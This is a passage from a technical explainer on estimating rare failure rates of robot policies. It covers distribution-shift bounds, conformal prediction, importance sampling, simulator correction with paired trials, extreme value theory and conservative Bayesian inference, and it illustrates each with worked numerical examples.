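Even without a shift, these bounds are of limited use for rare failures. With 10,000 environments, no training failures and no penalty for changing the probabilities, a tighter version of the formula still gives a bound of about 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. Testing a finished policy directly in 10,000 failure-free trials would give less than half that bound. The advantage of the PAC-Bayes guarantee is that developers can use the same environments to train the policy and to compute the bound.

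Majumdar and colleagues also derived a bound for shifted environments, using the same limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence as the third worst-case bound. They trained the simulated robot among mostly smaller obstacles and tested it among larger ones, with ε = 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the upper bound on the collision rate was 19.7%, and the actual rate was 8.2%. For a policy trained and tested among the smaller obstacles, the ordinary bound was 7.0%. Putting 7.0% into the third formula gives 19.4%, so nearly all of the increase from 7.0% to 19.7% comes from the allowance for the shift.

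An upper bound of 19.7% may be acceptable for a robot that already collides in 8% of trials. But for a robot that fails once in a million trials, the same allowance for shift would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 100. The researchers could also calculate ε exactly because they chose the distribution of obstacle sizes for both settings, whereas the developer of a kitchen robot has no formula for the distribution of kitchens.

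#### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past results to set a limit that the next result will probably not exceed. Suppose a robot completes 999 trials and the highest contact force in any of them is 60 N. If the next trial is like the others, each of the 1,000 trials is equally likely to have the highest force, so the chance that the next one exceeds 60 N is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds for any distribution of forces, but the past results determine the limit, so a tester who needs the force to stay below 50 N gets no guarantee.

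The 1 in 1,000 figure is an average over all the sets of 999 trials that the tester might have run. It is lower than the zero-failure bound for 999 trials, 0.3%, because that bound allows for the chance that the tester saw no failures in this set by luck. With either method, a guarantee at 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 10,000 trials or more.

The argument needs only *exchangeability*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally describes as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. This is a weaker assumption than independence. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes that averaging several distributions of independent results usually gives results that are exchangeable but not independent. For example, if a tester picks a kitchen at random and runs every trial there, the results share that kitchen's floor and lighting, but their order may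 still be arbitrary.

Exchangeability still requires test and deployment conditions to match, because it implies that every trial has the same distribution. If all 999 trials took place in one kitchen, the guarantee covers the next trial in that kitchen but not the first trial in another, because that trial would be the only one in a different kitchen.

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) bounded how much the guarantee weakens when the assumption fails. If the trials are independent and each is at a total variation distance of δ from deployment, the chance of exceeding the limit rises by at most about 2δ. With δ = 0.01, a guarantee that this chance is at most 0.1% weakens to at most about 2.1%. If the test trials all have the same distribution, the first worst-case formula gives a tighter bound of 1.1%, but their result also covers drifting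 conditions and dependent trials. They note that an additive increase matters most when the target error rate is very low, and they offer a multiplicative bound for one type of contamination.

They also give recent trials more weight, which helps when conditions change over time. Suppose each trial counts 99% as much as the one after it. If conditions changed suddenly 500 trials ago and have been stable since, the old trials can add at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percentage points, to the chance of exceeding the limit. Without the weighting, they could add much more.

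Discounting old trials quickly enough to keep up with a changing kitchen leaves too few effective trials to set limits on rare failures. If each trial counts 99% as much as the next, all the past trials together count as no more than 99, so the method cannot set a finite limit that the robot exceeds in less than 1% of trials. A limit for 1 in 10,000 requires each trial to count at least 99.99% as much as the next. After a sudden change, it then takes about 92,000 trials for the possible contribution of the old conditions to fall to 1 in 10,000.

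Barber and colleagues also recognise that if the new conditions have nothing in common with the old ones, no method can guarantee anything without further assumptions, however the weights are chosen. For a robot, one such assumption might be that a floor with a measured friction of 0.4 is as safe in a restaurant as in the laboratory.

### Recording conditions before and after release

The robot tests of 2025 and 2026 help mostly because they use named conditions instead of general measures of shift. The experiments with wet floors, faulty cameras and moved objects give a failure rate for each condition, which a developer can put into the weighted sum, at least for the robots tested. Better records of ordinary tests also help, because a developer can reweight results only if somebody noted the conditions.

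Cowling recorded the light level at six points for every block of trials, along with the joint positions, commands and images for all 1,340 scored episodes. The light readings show that the main comparison took place in roughly half the light of the demonstrations. The records also show that when the same trained policy ran twice on the same ten arrangements of balls, the two scores differed by two successes on average. A drop from eight successes to six in a new room could therefore easily be due to chance, and would be weak evidence that the room caused it.

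The test used the same ten arrangements of the balls for every policy. A developer could use the light records to reweight the results for any light level that occurred often enough in the test, but could not reweight them for ball positions that never occurred.

*Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, by Takeshi Ando of Panasonic, proposes a way to list what the evidence covers. A "site envelope" would set out the conditions in which a robot may operate, including space, lighting, network quality, the number of people nearby and local working rules. Papers would come with a card stating the number of trials, the human interventions and the known exclusions. No trial data support the proposal, and a list can contain only conditions that somebody has thought of. Buyers could still use it to check whether a test included wet floors, which they cannot learn from a success rate alone.

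For conditions missing from the list, Agia proposes monitoring the robot while it works. His monitors detect inconsistent movements and lack of progress without needing examples of failures, so a developer does not have to name the cause in advance. They may detect a problem on a new floor, but they do not predict how often the robot will encounter that floor.

A fleet can measure exposure much faster than a laboratory, but only once the robots are already working among customers. A fleet that makes 5,000 attempts a day has a 95% chance of meeting a condition present in 1 in 10,000 attempts at least once within six days. The logs must record that the condition was present, which is easy for low light and hard for a film of grease.

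The developer can use such logs to correct a claim without repeating the test. Suppose the delivery robot's first week of 35,000 episodes includes 1,400 on wet floors, or 4% instead of the expected 2%. Putting the new share into the weighted sum raises the upper bound on the overall failure rate from 0.59% to 1.0%. If the robot also fails in more than 20.4% of the wet-floor episodes, the upper bound for wet floors was wrong too, and the developer needs new trials on the kind of wet floor that the customers have.

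## Estimating rare failures by oversampling them

If 2% of the floors a robot encounters in use are wet, a developer can still run half of the trials on wet floors and correct for the excess afterwards. The overall failure rate is then 0.02 times the wet-floor failure rate plus 0.98 times the dry-floor failure rate. *Importance sampling* applies the same correction to thousands of possible scenes, each with its own frequency in deployment. Engineers use it to study structures, aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars.

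### Weighting failures back to their true frequency

The tester first chooses a *proposal*, a mix of test conditions that favours the risky ones, and draws the condition for each trial from it at random. If condition *i* has an exposure rate of *w*ᵢ in deployment and a share *t*ᵢ of the proposal, every trial under it gets the weight

*W* = *w*ᵢ/*t*ᵢ

A trial under a condition that the proposal includes ten times too often therefore has a weight of 0.1. After *n* trials,

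estimated failure rate = (*W*₁*F*₁ + *W*₂*F*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*F*ₙ) / *n*

where *F* is 1 for a trial that failed and 0 for one that succeeded.

If the robot fails at rate *r*ᵢ under condition *i*, that condition produces an average of *t*ᵢ*r*ᵢ failures per trial. Each failure is weighted by *w*ᵢ/*t*ᵢ, so *t*ᵢ cancels and leaves *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, the condition's contribution to the deployment failure rate. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate. This holds only if the exposure rates are correct and the proposal includes every condition under which the robot can fail in deployment.

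The delivery robot meets a wet floor in 1 episode out of 1,000 and fails in 30% of those, which accounts for 3 of its 4 failures per 10,000 episodes. In 2,000 ordinary trials it would meet about two wet floors. If the proposal draws wet floors half the time, the robot fails on them about 300 times in 2,000 trials, and each of these failures has a weight of 0.002. Together they give an estimate of 3 wet-floor failures per 10,000 episodes, with a typical random error of 0.16. Ordinary testing would need about 1.2 million trials to match that precision.

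The failure rate on dry floors is much harder to estimate. In about nine tests out of ten, none of the roughly 1,000 dry trials fails, and the overall estimate is close to 3 per 10,000. A single dry failure has a weight of almost 2 and raises the estimate to about 13 per 10,000. Over many tests the estimates average out to the correct 4 per 10,000, but hardly any single test gives that figure.

The best mix of trials for estimating the overall failure rate has about 5% wet floors, and it reduces the number of trials needed by a factor of 3.6. The gain is small because a quarter of this robot's failures happen at random on dry floors, and adding wet-floor trials does not make those failures more frequent.

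Testers often summarise the weights by an effective number of trials:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, this is *n*. For the half-wet test it is about 1,000 out of 2,000, because the wet trials get almost no weight in an average over all deployments. But the same test measures wet-floor failures as precisely as 1.2 million ordinary trials would. The effective number describes how well the trials represent ordinary use, so it can be a poor guide to how precisely they estimate a failure rate.

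### A simulated quadruped and a physical arm

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling on simulated and physical robots. They trained a small network to score how likely a scene was to end in failure, mainly to collect more training data from risky scenes. They then used the same scores to choose test scenes.

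The simulated Go2 walked over bumps and hollows. Each had one of ten distances, ten sideways positions, ten widths and ten heights, which makes 10,000 possibilities. At each step, the network scored the risk of all 10,000. If any scored high enough, the software chose one with probability proportional to its score 99% of the time, and chose uniformly among all 10,000 the other 1%. If none did, it always chose uniformly. A trial failed if the robot fell, hit its body or thigh with more than 80 N of force, got stuck or ran out of time.

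From 119,990 weighted trials, He and colleagues estimated that the original policy fails 3.58 times per 10,000 trials. At that rate, the same number of ordinary trials would produce about 43 failures. In the weighted trials, the original policy failed at least 681 times in the episodes they matched with an improved policy's episodes. They estimated the improved policy's failure rate at 1.47 per 10,000, from 120,000 weighted trials.

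The weights of the additional failures determine how much they improve the estimate. A trial's weight is the product of the weights at all its steps, and these products can differ enormously between trials. Thirty steps with a weight of 0.8 give a product of about 0.001, while 30 steps with a weight of 1.2 give about 237. The researchers' software therefore tracks the running product and can return to uniform sampling.

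In the physical test, an AgileX Piper arm running π0.5 had to put a banana on a plate. The network scored scenes from the positions of the banana and the plate in the first camera image. Each policy got 50 trials on the same scenes, and the weights gave an effective sample size of 12.44.

| Policy | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.15% | 6.22% to 16.72% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 18.05% | 9.43% to 28.25% |
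| Retrained on risky scenes | 6.05% | 1.83% to 11.93% |
| Original and risk-trained policies combined | 3.72% | 1.31% to 6.63% |

The combined policy uses the risk-trained policy in scenes with a score of at least 0.15 and the original policy in all others. He and colleagues calculated its result from the recorded trials of those two policies. When they applied the same rule to the policy retrained on random scenes, the estimate was 8.53%. The two combinations differ by 4.81 percentage points, with an interval from 0.00 to 9.90, so 50 trials were barely enough to tell them apart.

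They computed these intervals by resampling whole trials 100,000 times. They state that the intervals leave out uncertainty in the risk scores and the choice of threshold, and the variation from retraining the policies. The scoring network for the arm learned from only 99 episodes, and nobody checked it on separate ones.

The intervals may also omit the risk of failure in ordinary scenes. For example, a test might have 42 risky scenes, each with a weight of 0.25, and eight ordinary ones, each with a weight of 5, giving an effective number of 12.6. If seven of the risky trials fail and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimate is 3.5%, and resampling gives an interval from about 1.5% to 6%. These figures are close to those He and colleagues report, and their rule also sent eight of the 50 scenes to the original policy. Other sets of weights could produce similar figures.

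In that example, the eight ordinary scenes represent about 80% of deployment. Eight trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, and a single failure among them would have raised the estimate by 10 percentage points. Resampling misses this uncertainty because it only repeats observed results. The same scores also select the test scenes and decide which policy acts, so if the network wrongly rates a scene as safe, the robot handles it with the original policy and the tester seldom tries it.

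### Failure regions that the proposal misses

If a proposal distribution leaves out a whole kind of failure, the estimate will be too low, and the results may not reveal the error because the trials that would have shown it were never run. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* that these methods can miss the less likely kinds of failure.

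This often happens when software searches for the proposal. The *cross-entropy method*, a common way to search, starts with a broad proposal, simulates trials drawn from it, and ranks them by how close they came to failing. It then fits a new proposal to the closest trials and repeats until many trials fail. If the early rounds happen to contain few trials near one kind of failure, the search can move away from it and never return.

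Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, tested an improved version of this method on a mathematical problem with two random inputs and three separate regions of failure. They made failure progressively rarer and ran the method 50 times at each failure rate. In the table, the error is the difference between the average estimate and the true failure rate, as a percentage of the true rate. The spread is the typical variation between runs, as a percentage of the average estimate.

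| Failure threshold (higher means rarer) | Error of the average estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.4% | 60.7% |
| 3.5 | 15.1% | 32.4% |
| 4.0 | 22.6% | 18.3% |
| 4.5 | 24.2% | 7.4% |

As failure became rarer, the estimates became less accurate but agreed more closely with one another, so a tester who judged the method by its consistency would have trusted it most when it was least accurate. Gao and Karniadakis attribute the error to the search missing the third region. They knew the true rate only because they had also evaluated the formula on 100 million ordinary samples, which would be impossible with a physical robot.

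The paper's own method starts with a proposal that includes more extreme inputs and gradually narrows it. At the last setting, this reduced the error to 8.4%, but the spread rose to 15.2%. Giving the standard method six components instead of three to fit the regions didn't help, and its error at that setting was 30.9%.

The error can be far larger. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) simulated a diving F-16 whose automatic recovery system relied on drifting sensors. The aircraft hit the ground or stalled in about 6 of 10,000 ordinary simulations. The cross-entropy method with a common type of proposal distribution underestimated this failure rate by 99.9%, with almost no variation between runs. Its proposals produced stalls but no ground collisions.

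The missing collisions may not explain the whole error. The simulation had 202 random inputs, and weights tend to become very uneven with so many. The simpler type of proposal found both kinds of failure, but its estimates were still 49% too low on average and varied greatly between runs. A robot that takes new sensor readings many times in an episode also has many random inputs.

### Mixing in ordinary trials

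One protection is to draw some of the trials from the deployment mix. If a fraction α comes from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the deployment mix, no condition's share of the test can be less than 1 − α times its exposure rate. The highest possible weight is therefore

*W*max = 1 / (1 − α)

With half of the trials from each source, no weight exceeds 2. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to calculate a bound that holds for any finite number of trials. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

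estimate + √[2*V* ln(2/β) / *n*] + 7*W*max ln(2/β) / [3(*n* − 1)]

where *V* is the variance of the weighted results. The bound holds even if the proposal misses a region of failure, because the ordinary trials still have a chance of finding it.

When no trial fails, this protection makes the bound looser than ordinary testing would. The first two terms are zero, but at 95% confidence the third is still about 8.6*W*max/*n*. With half of the trials from each source, a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 172,000 failure-free trials. The deployment failure rate can be at most *W*max times the rate under the proposal, and using that fact directly reduces the number to about 60,000. Ordinary testing would take 29,956. Oversampling can make a known kind of failure much easier to measure, but it makes unknown kinds slightly harder to rule out, because fewer of the trials represent ordinary use.

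Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on the failure rate in simulations of a quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. Their software first learned roughly where failures occurred but missed some, so they took only 15% of the trials from the failure-prone region. After a million simulated flights, their bound was 1.38% and the ordinary bound was 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%. The gain was small partly because ordinary flights already failed often enough to measure. In a simpler simulation of a car braking behind another, where the software located the failures well, their bound approached the true rate much faster than the ordinary bound did.

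### Uncertain exposure rates

The weights are only as accurate as the exposure rates used to calculate them. If the delivery robot meets wet floors in 3 episodes per 1,000 instead of 1, its true failure rate is 10 per 10,000 instead of 4. The half-wet test would still give an estimate near 3 or 4 per 10,000 with a narrow interval, and more trials would only narrow it further. This error is a distribution shift, so the worst-case shift bounds apply.

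A researcher can avoid the problem by defining the deployment mix. For example, He and colleagues treated all 10,000 bumps as equally likely, so their failure rate of 3.58 per 10,000 rests on that assumption. They point out that such a pool may differ from physical deployment. Dietrich and colleagues' bound likewise requires a known formula for how often each condition occurs. For self-driving cars, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* notes that guarantees from importance sampling in simulation can be biased because the real mix of environments is hard to model.

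For a kitchen robot, a developer might know how often each dish appears on the menu, but probably not how often a pan's handle is greasy and turned towards the wall. A more detailed list of conditions is better for finding risky scenes, but it makes it harder to measure how often the robot encounters each condition.

### A million simulated trials

Oversampling is easiest in simulation, where software can set the friction or the lighting to any value, as in the ROBOGATE tests. Simulated trials also take so few resources that a developer can run a million of them. If none fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the simulated failure rate is about 3 in a million.

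This is a bound on the failure rate of the simulated robot. If the simulator gives wet wheels too much grip, the simulated robot may never slip, while the physical one still fails 3 times per 10,000 episodes. Another 100 million simulated trials would not reveal the difference, because more trials reduce only the random error, which is already very small after a million. A simulator that always shows the robot clean, correctly aligned camera images would also hide sensor failures.

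Realistic pictures are also weak evidence that a simulator's results carry over to physical robots, so *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking a simulator against paired simulated and physical measurements. One aim of such work is a simulator that ranks policies in the same order as physical tests and shows the same strengths and weaknesses, which is a weaker requirement than predicting a failure rate. A simulator could correctly rank two policies with simulated failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 even if both fail 20 times as often in reality.

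A million simulated trials are still useful for finding failures. If the simulated robot always drops a tall glass near the edge of a shelf, a tester can recreate that scene physically and see within a few trials whether the real robot drops it too. But this search can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Developers can also measure a simulator's error and subtract it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents a method for this, called SureSim. The tester draws a large number of scenes at random from the mix of interest and recreates all of them in simulation. The tester then runs a random few physically as well, so that each physical trial has a simulated partner. The corrected estimate is

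average simulated result over all scenes + average of (physical − simulated) over the pairs

For example, the simulated robot might fail in 4% of 10,000 scenes. In the 50 paired scenes, it might fail in two while the physical robot fails in five. The correction is then (5 − 2)/50, or 6 percentage points, and the corrected failure rate is 10%.

The resulting interval is valid no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, as long as the scenes are drawn independently from the same mix. If the physical and simulated results often disagree, the correction is uncertain and the interval is wide. In the paper's tests of two robot policies, SureSim needed 20% to 25% fewer physical trials for a similar interval. The paper also describes a case in which the simulator differed so much from reality that it gave no benefit. Another version of the method limits the loss in such cases by also calculating an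 interval from the physical trials alone.

How much a simulator can help depends on the correlation ρ between paired results. One standard method, called control variates, multiplies the simulator's correction by a factor chosen to suit that correlation. With *n* pairs and *k* additional simulated trials, it removes this share of the variance:

ρ² × *k* / (*n* + *k*)

*Sim2Val* (2025) tested it on a physical four-legged robot, measuring how closely the robot followed a commanded velocity for two seconds. With 200 pairs and 400 additional simulated trials, the correlation was only 0.07. The variance fell from 2.048 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.041 × 10⁻⁵, about as much as if one physical trial had been added to the 200. With a correlation of 0.9 and many simulated trials, the variance would fall by about 80%, so 40 pairs would give the same variance as roughly 200 physical trials.

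These savings apply to average performance. If the simulated robot fails once in a million trials and a developer tries to confirm that rate with 40 pairs, almost certainly neither robot will fail in any of them. The estimated correction is then zero, and the corrected estimate is still one in a million. The developer also can't calculate the correlation, because the results don't vary.

The physical robot can fail in scenes where the simulated one also fails or in scenes where the simulated one succeeds. Failures of the first kind are at most as common as simulated failures. Simulation alone cannot reveal failures of the second kind, and after 40 pairs with none, the 95% upper bound on their rate is 7.2%, about 72,000 times the simulated failure rate.

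To show that cases in the second group occur less than once in a million pairs, the developer would need about 3 million pairs without a case, as many physical trials as a test without a simulator. Testing pairs from scenes where the simulated robot fails takes far fewer physical trials. If the physical robot succeeds in most of them, the simulator overestimates the failure rate in those scenes. These pairs provide no evidence about physical failures in scenes where the simulated robot succeeds.

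### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures may still include near misses. A robot that stops 2 cm from someone's hand has succeeded, but a tester learns more by recording the distance than by recording only the success. *Extreme value theory* uses the most extreme results of a test to estimate how often even more extreme ones would occur.

In the 1970s, August Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands showed that results beyond a high threshold tend to follow the same family of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. This holds for most common distributions. The family is called the *generalised Pareto distribution*. Suppose a failure occurs when a measurement exceeds a limit *L*. The tester picks a lower threshold *u* that a fair number of trials exceed, and fits the curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. Then

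failure rate = (share of trials above *u*) × [1 + γ(*L* − *u*)/σ]^(−1/γ)

The scale σ describes how far results typically exceed the threshold, and the shape γ describes how quickly results become rarer farther beyond it. If γ is positive, very extreme results are relatively common. If γ is negative, no result can exceed *u* + σ/|γ|. If γ is zero, the bracketed term becomes e^(−(*L* − *u*)/σ).

For example, a walking robot completes 3,000 trials, and the tester records the highest force on its body in each. The force limit is 80 N, as in He and colleagues' tests. No trial reaches it, but 150 exceed 40 N, by an average of 5 N. The table gives the estimated failure rate for three shapes of the force distribution above 40 N, all with this average excess.

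| Shape γ | Scale σ | Estimated rate of forces above 80 N |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 5.75 N | 0 |
| 0 | 5 N | 17 in a million |
| 0.15 | 4.25 N | 141 in a million |

With 150 results above the threshold, the typical error in γ is about 0.08, so the data are consistent with any of these rows. Even the highest estimate is about a seventh of the ordinary zero-failure bound of 1 in 1,000. The tester gets this lower figure by assuming that forces between 40 and 80 N continue the same pattern. The test cannot confirm this assumption because few, if any, of its results come close to 80 N.

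The method needs a continuous *safety margin*, a measurement of how close each successful trial came to failing. In Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer's F-16 simulation, the margin is the smaller of the aircraft's height above the ground and its distance from the stalling angle, after both are scaled. For a walking robot, a tester could use the body's height or tilt. If a test has more than one kind of failure, each should have its own margin, because near-stalls, for example, are poor evidence about how often the aircraft will hit the ground.

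Road-safety researchers have used this approach because near misses between cars are much more common than crashes. In 2006, Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko applied it to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. They measured the margin as the time between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it. Their estimates showed a promising relationship with crash records but were very uncertain. Traffic suits the method because a small change in timing can turn a near miss into a crash.

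Many robot failures happen suddenly, without near misses beforehand. In the earlier grasp example, a squeeze of 7 to 9 N on a dry 0.5 kg object always leaves 2 to 4 N of spare grip. A curve fitted to those lifts would predict that the robot almost never drops anything. But a greasy handle suddenly reduces the grip below the object's weight, and the dry lifts give no sign that this could happen. Similarly, a camera cable may transmit perfect images until it breaks.

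## Using evidence from before the test and from earlier versions

Developers usually have some evidence before a test begins, for example from simulation, similar robots or an earlier version of the policy. The manufacturer of a camera cable may also know how often such cables break, even if a test gives no sign of it. *Bayesian inference* combines this evidence with the test results.

Before the test, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are the *prior*. After the test, the assessor multiplies each one by the chance that a robot with that failure rate would produce the observed results, then rescales the products to add up to 1. These new probabilities are the *posterior*. Bayesian confidence in a claim is the posterior probability that the claim is true, unlike the 95% in a zero-failure bound.

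Strigini (2025) gives an example from aviation. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100 flights. A passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is a bad one. A bad model would probably have an accident early, so the risk falls quickly if none occurs. After 500 flights without an accident, it is about 7 in a million. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) argues that risk figures should include the possibility that the safety assessment was wrong, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

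Evidence about rare failures accumulates much more slowly. The table shows the effect of 3,000 failure-free trials on the claim that a robot fails at most once in 10,000 trials. The last three rows use beta distributions from Salako and Zhao, all with an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Prior | Confidence before the test | Confidence after 3,000 failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|
| All failure rates equally likely | 0.01% | 26% |
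| Beta(2, 20,000) | 60% | 67% |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 63% | 73% |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 83% | 93% |

Depending on the prior, the same trials support anywhere from 26% to 93% confidence. They have little effect on the last three priors because a robot that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 74% chance of passing the test, and a robot that never fails is certain to pass. Since both robots would usually pass, a pass is only weak evidence for one over the other.

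### The least favourable prior

Few assessors could justify a complete prior distribution such as Beta(0.1, 1,000). In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only the few beliefs that their evidence supports. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

Suppose the claim is that a robot fails at most once in 1,000 trials. The developers aimed for 1 in 10,000, and the assessor is 90% confident that they achieved it. Let *p* be the claimed rate, *ε* the developers' target and *θ* the prior confidence in that target. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that the least favourable prior has only two possible failure rates. After a test without failures, a robot that met the target fails at exactly *ε*, so it passes as rarely as the stated belief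 allows. A robot that missed the target fails at just above *p*, so it passes as often as possible while still making the claim false. After *n* failure-free trials,

confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With *θ* = 90%, confidence reaches 95% after 830 trials, or about 28 hours at two minutes each. The zero-failure bound needs 2,995 trials, or 100 hours. The saving depends on the prior confidence:

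| Prior confidence in the target of 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to the claim that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

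The method cannot support a claim stricter than the target, however long the test, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below 1 in 10,000 and the least favourable prior therefore gives them no probability. Claims just above the target also need many trials. With *θ* = 90%, a claim of 1.1 failures in 10,000 would take about 75,000 trials, while the zero-failure bound would take about 27,000 for the same claim.

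The least favourable prior also depends on the question. After 100 failure-free trials, the two-rate prior above gives an average failure rate of 1.8 in 10,000. But the assessor's beliefs are also consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the 10% of robots that missed the target, which gives an average of 4.9 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing one question's worst-case prior for another question leads to unjustified optimism.

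### Should a safety claim depend on a prior?

A frequentist statistician would object that priors make a safety claim depend on opinion. The developer above needs 830 trials or 5,710, depending on a number that nobody measured, and a company eager to release its robot has a reason to choose 90%. The zero-failure bound does not use a prior and, if its assumptions hold, is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the robot's failure rate.

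Bayesians reply that someone deciding whether to release a robot wants to know how likely this robot is to be safe, and the frequentist 95% is not that probability. Suppose an assessor is only 10% confident before testing that the robot meets the target. After 2,995 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, but the conservative Bayesian probability that the claim is true is only 62%.

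A prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely also expresses an opinion. For the robot, it would mean starting out 99.9% sure that the failure rate is above 1 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues found that using this prior requires almost exactly as many miles as the classical method.

The frequentist objection is stronger for learned robots than for simpler machines. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *θ* on the share of similar systems that later proved free of the faults in question, but few earlier robots have known tail failure rates. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes justifying strong enough priors for driverless cars as an unsolved problem. A developer can at least record *θ* and the reasons for it before the test, then report the result for several values of *θ* alongside the zero-failure bound.

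### When more successes lower confidence

The formula above assumes independent trials. Salako and Zhao examined what happens when the assessor has some doubt about this. They used the three beta priors in the first table and a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The assessor put 5% probability on successive results being positively correlated and another 5% on their being negatively correlated.

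Confidence rose towards certainty as failure-free tests accumulated when independence was assumed. When doubt about independence was included, conservative confidence rose almost as fast at first, then peaked and fell towards zero. This happened with all three priors, though it took longest with the prior with the highest initial confidence.

The robot example shows why. Let the assessor keep 90% confidence in the target and split the remaining 10% equally. One half covers robots that fail independently at just above 1 in 1,000. The other half covers robots with the same failure rate whose trials all have the same outcome, the extreme case of the Klotz model. Such a robot has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of any length. The confidence is then

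0.9(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + 0.05(1 − *p*)ⁿ + 0.05(1 − *p*)]

| Failure-free trials | Confidence if trials are certainly independent | Confidence with 5% belief in total dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 99% | 93% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 87% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 47% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

The first few thousand successes are mostly evidence against the independent bad robots. Further successes are also evidence against the good ones, because a robot that fails once in 10,000 trials has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, while the totally dependent robot still has a 99.9% chance. Eventually, total dependence is the only explanation in the prior that makes the record likely.

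An assessor can conclude that a robot with 100,000 successes is probably much better than its target only if they gave that possibility some probability before the test. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), considers a nuclear protection system simple enough that an assessor is 70% confident it has no faults. With that prior confidence, failure-free tests never reduce confidence in the bound. If the assessor also gave a 5% probability to test results being positively correlated, confidence would rise towards 93% but no further, because a faultless system and one whose test results are totally dependent would produce the same record.

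That solution is hardly available for learned policies. Salako and Zhao say that driverless-car software cannot be expected to be fault-free because it relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same is true of a VLA policy.

The other solution is to gather evidence against the pessimistic explanations for a clean record. A tester can stage a few drops and collisions to check that the recording system detects them, and can spread the trials over many separately prepared rooms and robots. If this reduced the belief in total dependence from 5% to 1%, and the other 4 percentage points moved to the other kinds of bad robot, confidence would reach 95% after about 1,000 trials and peak at 98%. Confidence would still fall if the test continued long enough, but the developer could stop before then.

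### Tests with some failures

A few failures can stop the decline in confidence. One dropped cup among thousands of successes rules out total dependence between trials, because totally dependent trials would all have the same outcome. In their companion paper, Salako and Zhao show that an assessor's confidence can then approach certainty as further successes accumulate. In some cases it ends up higher than it would have without any failures.

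The test must then be much longer. In Salako and Zhao's driverless-car example, each additional failure greatly increased the number of miles required, and consecutive failures increased it further. If the assessor's belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as their prior confidence in the target, a few isolated failures reduce conservative confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to check before testing whether their prior evidence is strong enough for any result to be useful.

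Even when trials are certain to be independent, a failure means that many more of them are needed. In the robot example with *θ* = 90%, the developer needs 830 trials if none fails. If one fails, the least favourable prior changes, because a robot that met the target might be so reliable that it would hardly ever fail in a test of this length. The single failure is then strong evidence that the robot misses the target.

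To limit this effect, the assessor has to state the robot's lowest plausible failure rate. If that rate is 1 in a million, the developer needs about 7,660 trials, compared with about 4,740 for an ordinary bound that allows one failure. If it is 1 in 100 million, the developer needs about 12,250. Stating this rate had no effect on the failure-free test.

Zhao and colleagues found the same reversal for driverless cars. The classical method requires about 5 billion miles of driving to show that a fleet with 43 deaths has a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The conservative method requires 79 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers.

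### Failures recorded without their type

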